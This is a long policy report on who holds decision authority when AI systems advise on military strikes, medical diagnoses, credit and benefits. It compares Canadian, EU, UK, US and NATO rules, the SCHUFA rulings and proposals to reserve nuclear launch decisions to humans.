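# Who decides when AI advises: rules on human authority over critical decisions

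## What a rule on decision authority is, and why AI creates the need for one

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a particular decision, held by a named person or office that is accountable for the decision. A rule on decision authority establishes who holds that right, such as which commander may order an air strike, which doctor may sign a diagnosis, or which loan officer may refuse credit. Armies, hospitals and banks had such rules long before they had computers. When those older rules were written, it was safe to assume that whoever had the right to decide also weighed the evidence.

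Software now does much of that weighing. AI systems propose targets, score loan applicants and mark suspected bleeding on brain scans, and a person then approves or rejects the result. The US-Israeli war against Iran, which began in February 2026, shows the scale this can reach. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's average was at least one target every 86 seconds or so, though many people worked in parallel, so this does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. Still, the former officials in O'Connor's account think that the software largely did what it was programmed to do, and that the humans behind it may have been unable to keep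 up. A rule that only requires a commander's approval does not address that problem.

### The steps of a decision

Research on automation usually divides a task into four stages. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) lists them as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For questions of authority, "selecting an action" needs to be split into recommending and authorising, because most of the trouble with AI arises between those two. Someone also has to review the result. The five steps are then gathering information (including analysis), recommending, authorising, carrying out and reviewing.

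When gathering intelligence for a strike on a building that may be a weapons store, an officer may rely on a platform like Palantir's MetaConstellation. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe it as combining satellite images, radar, acoustic sensor data and social media posts. Vision models pick out vehicles and structures, and language models search text for the location and intent of hostile actors. Software has therefore already filtered the information about the building before the officer sees it.

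Recommending comes next. The Israeli system Gospel locates and evaluates buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure from drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Its companion, Lavender, covers people. It combines patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score, ranks people by it, and flags those at the top for possible lethal action. (What outsiders know of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.)

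Israel says that a human operator must always authorise a lethal or destructive action. A machine can take this step too, if someone launches a weapon that picks its own target. AI can also help carry out a strike that a person has authorised. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that keeps a drone on its target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, who can then no longer call off the attack. For the review step, Wood and colleagues list battle-damage assessment and post-mission analysis among the jobs that AI may do on autonomous aircraft. If the recommendation and the assessment rely on the same faulty data, the review may well confirm the mistake.

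A hospital follows the same sequence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a possible brain haemorrhage. An AI tool analyses the CT scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the image and decides on treatment. A senior radiologist later audits such decisions, using software that records diagnoses and flags possible errors. Under fully automated triage, the clinician would have almost no role.

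*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) gives as a basic principle that automating the gathering of information, its analysis or the execution of a decision brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision itself. This is a generalisation across many kinds of task, few of them like a bombing campaign, and the early steps can still cause harm. People find it harder to spot and correct an AI system's errors as the task becomes more complex. Wood and colleagues add that an intelligence tool and a tool that recommends targets can make the same mistake equally badly, and that they differ only in how much depends on the output.

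### Systems that advise and systems that act

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Such systems date from the 1970s, when designers wrote elaborate decision trees by hand. Current systems learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross rightly treats the two as separate risks in *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*.

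Target recommendation systems and weapons with narrow autonomy go wrong in different ways. Wood and colleagues worry that target recommendation can lead to offloading, in which a person hands over the choice of who might live or die while still nominally making it. A weapon with narrow autonomy mostly raises the simpler question of whether it works reliably. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s. It makes no recommendations for a person to rubber-stamp. The human decision comes earlier, when a commander chooses where and when to launch it.

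So a system that leaves a person in charge can make it less clear who has authority than one that doesn't. Rules written for weapons can also fail to cover it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that in the Iran war AI automated or advised on parts of the "kill chain" (the sequence of finding, tracking and attacking a target) before and after anyone aims and fires, whereas the US definitions focus on the weapon. A headquarters could comply with every rule on autonomous weapons and still approve targets that no one there had examined.

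A weapon's hardware also does not determine which kind of system it is. The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each engagement. The drone reportedly operates with less autonomy than it is capable of because its designers and users chose to limit it. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is a less clear case. Its manufacturer, STM, says that human operators fully perform its precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously there, which STM disputes.

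### Human in, on and in command of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role when an AI system is used. With a "human in the loop", the system acts only after a person approves. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. "Human in command" is broader and means that people decide whether to use the system, what to use it for, and which of the other two arrangements to apply.

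*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) takes its civilian examples from clinical trials. A human is in the loop when an AI system screens candidates for a trial and a researcher checks its selections against each patient's history. A human is on the loop when a system processes reports of non-serious side effects on its own and passes to a person those it cannot handle, such as a report whose seriousness is in doubt. The second arrangement saves a great deal of work, but a person who looks only at what the system flags will miss any error it fails to flag. The Altius is a military example of both arrangements, with a human on the loop in Anduril's marketing and in the loop in the company's chief executive's description of its use.

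Being in command is the role of whoever has authority above the level of the individual case. The phrase dates back at least to 2017, when the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, used it. The committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, said in its press release *Artificial Intelligence* that people should control "if, when and how AI is used". A hospital's clinical lead is in command in this sense when they suspend a diagnostic tool for certain conditions after a run of errors. So is a military authority that fields a drone capable of acting autonomously, but only on the condition that an operator consents to each attack.

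The phrases are inexact. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) takes "in the loop" to mean human intervention in every decision cycle, which it says "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Its definition of "on the loop" includes human intervention during the system's design. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate "in command" with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions, which most people would call being in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier US directive of 2012, notes that "human in the loop" never appeared in US defence policy, although many people believed that the policy required one. A rule that relies on one of these phrases alone doesn't specify what the human is supposed to do.

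### Why authority becomes unclear

The person who decides has usually not built the model and often cannot inspect it. An officer who doubts a human analyst can ask how she reached her view, but many machine-learning systems produce outputs that no one can usefully explain. Even a clear explanation may not supply the kind of reasoning the decision requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that decision support can substitute statistical inference for the qualitative judgments that the law of war demands. A high score from Lavender means that a person's data resemble a certain pattern, and someone still has to judge whether the law permits an attack on that person.

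A high volume of recommendations makes this worse. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who must clear 300 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has an average of two minutes for each, with no breaks, and any extra time for a doubtful case must come from the others. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, also makes careful review less likely. Productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, which Gaube and colleagues mention, can have the same effect. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is surely right, but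 they also need enough time to do so.

At the far end, the formal decider merely confirms the system's output. The clearest legal treatment of this comes from consumer credit. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate whether people will repay, and banks use the scores when they formally decide on loans. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as such a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, traces the ruling to the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's step counted, applicants would lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

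The ruling governs personal data, not warfare, and it depends on how the banks actually behaved. But its approach of looking at how often the person departs from the recommendation is also useful in other fields. A very high rate of agreement may mean that people are deferring to the system or that its recommendations are very good, so someone has to check whether people reject the bad ones.

Approval can also become outdated before an attack takes place. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, which raises the question of whether the drones should hunt them down one by one. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and if the swarm breaks the laws of war, it is unclear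 whether the commander is legally liable.

### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Much of the confusion comes from treating authority, responsibility and accountability as the same thing. Authority is the right to decide. Responsibility is the duty to act with care when making or checking a decision. Accountability is the obligation to answer for the decision afterwards, to a superior, a court or the person harmed.

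One person may hold all three, as a doctor working alone often does, but AI tends to separate them. Gaube and colleagues list authority and responsibility as separate entries in their template for documenting oversight. Suppose the hospital's clinical safety officer must monitor whether the scan-reading tool is getting worse over time. If she notices that it is but has no power to suspend it, she has responsibility without authority, which Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control. Kandikatla and Radeljić use a harsher term from the literature, the "moral crumple zone", in which a human absorbs the blame for a failure that began in an opaque system, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs a crash. They hold that authority must include the independence to question and challenge what the system produces.

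Adding more people doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of the two formally designated overseers would take full responsibility, because each could assume the other had checked.

Another difficulty is accountability, which cannot rest with the machine. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) quotes an old IBM training manual, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion does not quite follow, since a commander who launches a Harpy can answer for having launched it. How far a person can fairly answer for a machine's choice depends on how well that person could predict it, and prediction becomes harder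 as systems grow more complex and begin to behave in ways that nobody programmed.

### The five questions

A framework for decisions of this kind has to answer five questions.

1. Which decisions does it cover? In the SCHUFA case the step that mattered came before the formal decision, so a framework that covers only the final signature may miss it.
2. Who decides? The answer has to be a person or office with the power to refuse, and not merely someone whose approval the procedure happens to require.
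3. With what time and information? Two minutes and a risk score may be enough for some decisions and hopeless for others.
4. After what prior approval? The European Commission's principle is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A weapon that acts too fast for anyone to stop would then have to earn most of its trust before anyone switches it on.
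5. With what later review? Someone has to be able to reconstruct what the system recommended, what the person knew and why the decision went as it did, and people who suffered harm need somewhere to take their complaint.

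## Sorting decisions: which need a human and which no machine may take

No government has enough staff to check every output of its AI systems, so frameworks usually sort decisions by the harm a wrong one could do and require a human only above some threshold. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe the usual procedure, which is to classify the use by its effect on people, assess the risk, and then choose a form of oversight to match. In their scheme, clinical decision support needs a person in the loop, while financial fraud detection needs only someone to monitor the system and intervene occasionally.

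The most important considerations are how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect and how much time there is to decide. These can conflict. A claimant can appeal a refused benefit, but an appeal that succeeds after six months is little use to someone who lost their home in the third. Small harms can also add up. A system that wrongly refuses 1% of 200,000 applicants harms 2,000 people, even if no single refusal is severe.

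Time pressure makes decisions harder to sort, since some of those that most deserve careful human thought leave no time for it. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can slow down urgent medical decisions. In defence, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would ban most autonomous weapons but let supervised ones defend a base or a ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons could fire only at objects such as missiles and drones, never at people.

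### Canada's four levels

Canada uses a calculation to sort decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has bound new federal systems since April 2020. It covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that a system is in scope if it contributes to such a decision at any point, even when an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include software that summarises a client's file for an officer and software that recommends denying a benefit. A program that only applies a fixed rule from the regulations, such as a minimum age of 18, is out of scope.

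The department responsible for a system then fills in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Impact accounts for up to 52 of these points and includes effects on rights, health and income, how long the effects last and how reversible they are. The data can add up to 55 points, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

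| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High impact, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision, with specific points for human intervention along the way |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | As for Level III |

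The last column follows the directive's 2023 text. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, senior-level accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft it circulated in November 2024, in GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, did not move the line between Levels II and III. It added that humans can override the system at every level, and that at Levels III and IV they review its recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting a US risk framework to Canadian rules.

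Points make the sorting consistent and easy to check, but, oddly, severe and irreversible harm is not enough by itself to bring in a human. A system with the worst possible answers on both impact and type of decision would score 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. To reach Level III, it would need about 26 more points from its data, its algorithm or other features. Most systems that could hurt people this badly would probably get them, if only because they use sensitive personal data.

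The deduction for safeguards can also move a system from Level III, which requires human involvement, to Level II, where the system may decide alone. For example, a system that scores 95 points, or 56%, is at Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 81, or 48%, which is Level II. The deduction has some justification, since a well-tested system with a good appeals process is less dangerous than a carelessly built one. But audit trails and privacy protections do not make an irreversible decision reversible, and in this example the credit for them removes human involvement, the only safeguard that operates before the decision takes effect.

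Under the tool's instructions, departments must choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. A department that knows little about its system can therefore get a lower risk score than one that has studied the same system closely. Departments must repeat the assessment before launch, which should leave fewer unknowns, but the highest score would be a safer default.

### Lists in Europe and the United States

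The EU's AI Act relies on lists instead of points. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as medical devices. They also include uses in eight areas named in an annex, among them education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the annex, it must weigh how severe the harm could be, whether it could affect many people and how easily anyone could correct or reverse the outcome. These criteria are much like Canada's, but officials apply them once to a whole category of use instead of to each system.

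Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow for effective human oversight, but the Act generally does not require a human to make the final decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in the annex and a year later for products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", such as a military targeting system. If a police force later adopted the same software, the Act would apply to that use.

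Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to US federal agencies in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, though an agency can rebut the presumption for a particular system if its officials explain in writing why the definition does not fit. High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained operators, suitable human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, for example where one would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum exempts national security systems, which include most of what the military would use in combat.

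### One benefit refusal under three sets of rules

Suppose a public agency that pays disability benefits uses software that reads an application and the medical records, estimates whether the applicant qualifies, and recommends refusal. An officer looks at the screen and confirms the refusal.

Canada's rules clearly cover the system, because the guide lists recommending the denial of a benefit as an example. At 95 points, the officer must make the final decision. But if the department has earned the safeguard deduction, the software could send the refusal by itself, even though the applicant would lose the same income.

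In the EU, this use is on the high-risk list, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not cover profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and estimating someone's capacity for work from their records is surely profiling. From December 2027, the agency would therefore need a system that a person can effectively oversee. Whether a person must make the decision depends mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" but allows them if national law authorises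 them with suitable safeguards.

Under the memorandum, AI that a US federal agency uses to rule on requests for critical federal benefits is presumed to be high-impact. The agency would have to test the system, assess its impact, provide suitable oversight and offer an appeal, but it could largely decide what form the oversight takes. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so if a state runs the benefit, as with many US programmes, the applicant depends on whatever rules the state has.

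Of the three, only the Canadian directive explicitly requires a human to make this refusal, and only if the point total is high enough. The European and US rules put more weight on the quality of the system and the chance to challenge it, which may well protect applicants better than a hurried officer would. A "high-risk" or "high-impact" label therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a human must decide.

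### When "support" settles the matter

If the rules restrict only decisions made entirely by machine, an agency can escape them by placing a person at the end of the process, such as the officer who confirms the refusal. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa, like the EU, prohibit solely automated decisions by default. Brazil, Québec and Uganda allow them but give the people affected some protections, often including the right to ask a human to review the decision. Under either kind of law, whether a decision is covered can depend on whether it counts as "solely" automated.

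In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in its own right. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret. The main dispute was over SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

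The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument but did not make credit scoring illegal. Article 22 still permits automated decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law supplied a valid basis. A scoring company now needs one of these grounds, and the safeguards that come with them, even though a bank employee signs the letter.

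The ruling applies only where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the Court gave no percentage for "strongly". The threshold hardly mattered in SCHUFA's case, where refusals were nearly automatic. It would matter for a lender that overrules one score in ten, or for an agency whose officers confirm 99 refusals in 100 but spend twenty minutes on each. It is also less clear how far the reasoning applies to the disability benefit, where a single agency runs the software and makes the decision. The Court was worried about a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision. Within one agency, the dispute would be about whether the officer really takes part in the decision.

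A second ruling, in February 2025, made the duty to explain more concrete. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. A framework that sorts decisions only by harm to one person would rank this minor refusal at the bottom, even though the same credit check may count against that person with every landlord and lender.

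Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes how the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default, so that solely automated decisions are now lawful unless they rely on specially protected data such as health records. People still have the right to be told about the decision, make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement", which appears to cover the officer who only clicks. Critics nonetheless argue that the new law is ambiguous and encourages token involvement. The wording helps only if someone investigates what the officer did. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

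The AI Act and the US memorandum contain tests much like the Court's. The AI Act's test is whether an output materially influences the outcome, and the memorandum's is whether it is a principal basis for the decision. They differ from the Court's test mainly in who applies them. Judges ruled against SCHUFA, more than two years after the German court had referred the question to them. Under the AI Act, the company supplying the system applies the test at first, and must document why its product is not high-risk. Under the US memorandum, the agency that wants to use the system applies it. Both the company and the agency have an interest in finding that the test is not met.

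Canada's directive avoids this problem on paper because it covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. But labels still matter in practice, because departments describe their own systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian government's register of AI systems, published in November 2025. It found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that the entries tended to present AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making". The entries gave plenty of information about technical capabilities and efficiency but little about the discretion and training of the people using the systems. The study examined the register's wording, not the systems themselves, so it cannot show that any department avoided an assessment. The register was also an early version compiled from existing documents.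 Still, a reader would struggle to tell from it which of the 409 tools effectively settle somebody's case.

The 2024 draft of Canada's amendment would partly remedy this by requiring departments to document each time a human overrides the system and to use the findings to spot problems. If the benefit officers in the example had confirmed all 5,000 recommended refusals, the lack of overrides would at least give someone a reason to ask whether the officers were making the decisions themselves.

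### Nuclear launch as a reserved decision

None of these frameworks covers war, where mistakes are most severe and least reversible. Besides the European and US exclusions, the Canadian directive leaves out the Canadian Armed Forces because they are not legally a department, though it covers the civilian Department of National Defence. The Canadian government also exempts national security systems but urges departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can.

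The strictest class is the reserved decision, which the rules forbid any machine to take. Canada's Levels III and IV come close, but a department can rescore its system or apply for an exception. Governments have tried to write a rule for launching nuclear weapons that no score or official can relax. This is the easiest case for such a rule, because the harm is as severe and irreversible as any and could affect millions of people, and no commercial or administrative benefit has to be given up. The difficulty is that a president might have ten minutes or less to respond, since an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive and officers must first detect and assess the attack.

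The US has long held that a human decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end their use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice a president receives. But the promise was a statement of policy, and a later administration can drop it.

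In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck tried to turn the principle into law. Their bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon system that launches a nuclear weapon or selects targets for one, but would have allowed such systems under "meaningful human control". Congress did not pass it.

The main international step came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first such joint statement, and it matters because each might otherwise fear that the other is automating its response. But it is a single sentence that does not define control, provide a means of verification, or mention warning systems.

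US law is hardly firmer than the Lima statement. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law a month after the Lima meeting, declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Unlike the Lima statement, the act also mentions checking that orders come from the command authorities. But this declaration of policy prohibits nothing specific, and the act sets no penalty or procedure for dealing with anyone who ignores it.

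Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would categorically ban the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee reported the bill, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 15 June. The ban has support from both parties, but Liang describes the future of the wider AI provisions as uncertain because the House committee's version is sparer and defers more to the Pentagon.

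### What a ban on the decision leaves out

Suppose the ban becomes law, and an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports a 96% probability that 40 missiles are on their way. Another system proposes a response, with targets. The president has eight minutes, reads both reports and gives the order to launch. Everyone involved has complied with the ban because no machine decided to launch, even though machines supplied the reason for launching, the targets and most of what the president knew.

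The same problem arose in SCHUFA, but the Court's solution does not work here. A court can examine thousands of loan applications to see how often the lender followed the score, but no comparable record exists for launch decisions. Exercises could provide some evidence of how leaders treat a machine's warning, but people may behave differently when they know they are in an exercise.

The nearest real case, which predates modern AI, occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. A rule reserving the launch decision to a human would not have changed Petrov's part, because he was not deciding whether to launch. The important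 safeguard was having someone in the warning chain who was free to doubt the computer and had grounds to do so. A model that reported only a single confident probability would give such an officer much less basis for doubt.

Gillibrand's bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or for the "execution" of a launch or detonation. The committee's text leaves out the targeting ban, as Liang notes. There is a good argument for including it. Presidents choose from options that planners have prepared, so whoever or whatever draws up the options has already made much of the decision.

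Even Gillibrand's bill would put conditions on AI in warning systems rather than ban it. Its definition of "high-consequence" AI names nuclear command, control and communications. Uses in that class would need a senior official's written approval and an identifiable human decision-maker with access to the basis for the system's outputs "to the extent technically feasible". With an opaque model, that access could be very limited. The definition is also loosely drafted. It covers uses that the Secretary of Defense designates, but the categories the Secretary must designate do not include nuclear warning by name. The last category broadly covers risks such as death or "strategic surprise", which ought to include a false warning of nuclear attack, but a reluctant Secretary might disagree.

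A total ban on AI in nuclear warning would have drawbacks. Computers have processed early-warning data for decades, and better software might avoid mistaking sunlight on clouds for missiles. A ban on anything that counts as AI could also cover programs that predict when a radar needs maintenance. These are fair reasons to regulate AI in warning systems instead of prohibiting it, but they do not explain why the rules should be looser for warning than for targeting. Planners usually choose nuclear targets in peacetime, when people have months to check a machine's suggestions, but people have far less time to check a warning.

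A more useful rule for missile warning would keep the sources of evidence independent. The United States already seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites that detect a launch and radars that track the missile, so that one fault cannot produce a convincing false alarm. If a single AI model interprets both feeds, an error in the model can corrupt both. The law could require that at least one feed reach human officers without passing through the AI system that interprets the other.

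## Naming the person who decides

A rule that reserves nuclear launch for humans does not specify which human decides. Many rules on AI likewise call for "a human" or "an operator", and the organisation finds out only after an accident whether that meant the analyst, the shift supervisor or the general. To assign authority properly, a rule has to name an office, define its powers, limit how far the holder can delegate them, provide a deputy and specify where doubtful cases go.

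### What an assignment contains

Rules usually name an office, such as brigade commander, because people go on leave and change jobs. But only a person can answer for a decision, so someone also has to log who held the office and when. Many people can share the checking, but one person should give the approval. Otherwise each may assume another has checked, which was the risk with the two overseers of the hiring system.

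The scope of a person's power to decide can depend on place, type of target, expected harm or amount of money. Delegating that power also needs limits. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires the heads of the ministry's main spending areas to ensure that anyone they give authority over AI has suitable qualifications, experience and resources. When a system moves from development into service, the senior officer responsible for AI in the organisation handing it over must check that the receiving organisation has proper lines of accountability, and the counterpart there must understand and accept the risk. A rule on lethal decisions should also settle whether a delegate may delegate again, because authority tends to pass down to whoever is on shift when this is allowed.

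Escalation is the part most likely to fail under time pressure. In an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, a hypothetical commander receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 a.m. from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94 and 90 seconds to decide. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The commander has to ask over the radio whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's, because nobody settled it beforehand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning from roundtables held by Australia's financial regulators. Participants said that boards must settle who has escalation authority before a crisis, because fast-moving incidents leave little chance to escalate.

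If a superior takes four minutes to answer and the decision must be made within 90 seconds, the outcome depends on the rule for what happens without an answer. A strike on a building should normally not go ahead. If a missile is heading towards a ship, doing nothing could kill the crew, so a superior has to authorise defensive fire in advance, against a defined kind of object.

The table applies these points to a case in which a decision-support system has recommended a strike on a suspected weapons store. The offices and limits are invented.

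| Decision | Who holds it | Limits | If absent or in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the building forward as a target | Head of the targeting cell | Cannot approve the strike | Deputy head; doubtful identification goes back to the analysts |
| Approve the strike | Brigade commander | Own sector only, no civilian deaths expected; may delegate to the deputy commander, who may not delegate further | Division commander; no answer means no strike |
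| Call off the strike | Brigade commander, legal adviser or weapon operator | Only the division commander can reinstate it | Any one of the three can act alone |
| Change the system's confidence threshold or data sources | Division commander | The targeting cell and the contractor may propose changes but not approve them | The old setting stays |
| Suspend the system | Brigade or division commander | Only the division commander can restart it | The duty officer may suspend it for 12 hours |

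Only one particular person can approve the strike, but any of three people can stop it. The brigade will miss some legitimate targets as a result, which seems acceptable when the alternative is a mistake nobody can reverse. The Cove suggests that a second officer also check strikes above a set level of risk, with the unit fixing that officer's rank and the maximum delay in advance. The second officer needs a source of information other than the first officer's screen to check the decision independently.

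### Four military formulas

National and allied policies are much less specific than this table. The main ones rely on four phrases, which people often use as if they meant the same thing.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons with autonomous functions be "designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...". Taken literally, this is a requirement about design, so a weapon can satisfy it even if a particular commander exercises no judgment. However, according to the US Department of War's summary of the directive, a separate provision requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A commander can also exercise judgment before launch, so nobody has to be able to recall the weapon afterwards.

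The word "appropriate" deliberately leaves the level open. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited in Just Security's analysis, the United States explained that the right level varies with the weapon's operating environment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the directive's ambiguities when it reissued the text that year. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had not changed and was a centrepiece of the US position in UN discussions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update in June 2026, but the wording here is from the 2023 text.

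Officials sometimes describe the standard as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the phrase about judgment does not guarantee this.

The British phrase is "context-appropriate human involvement". "Involvement" is weaker than "judgment" or "control". According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), it can mean live supervision or merely setting the limits within which a weapon operates. For example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. But the same policy rules out developing fully autonomous weapons and requires human involvement throughout a weapon's life, from design onwards. JSP 936 adds a potentially valuable record-keeping requirement.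 For every agreed use, someone must record where the human involvement takes place and who is ultimately accountable, and must re-examine both if the use changes.

NATO's 2021 principles on military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The second phrase concerns who answers for the outcome, so an ally could comply by naming an officer who had no practical means of changing it.

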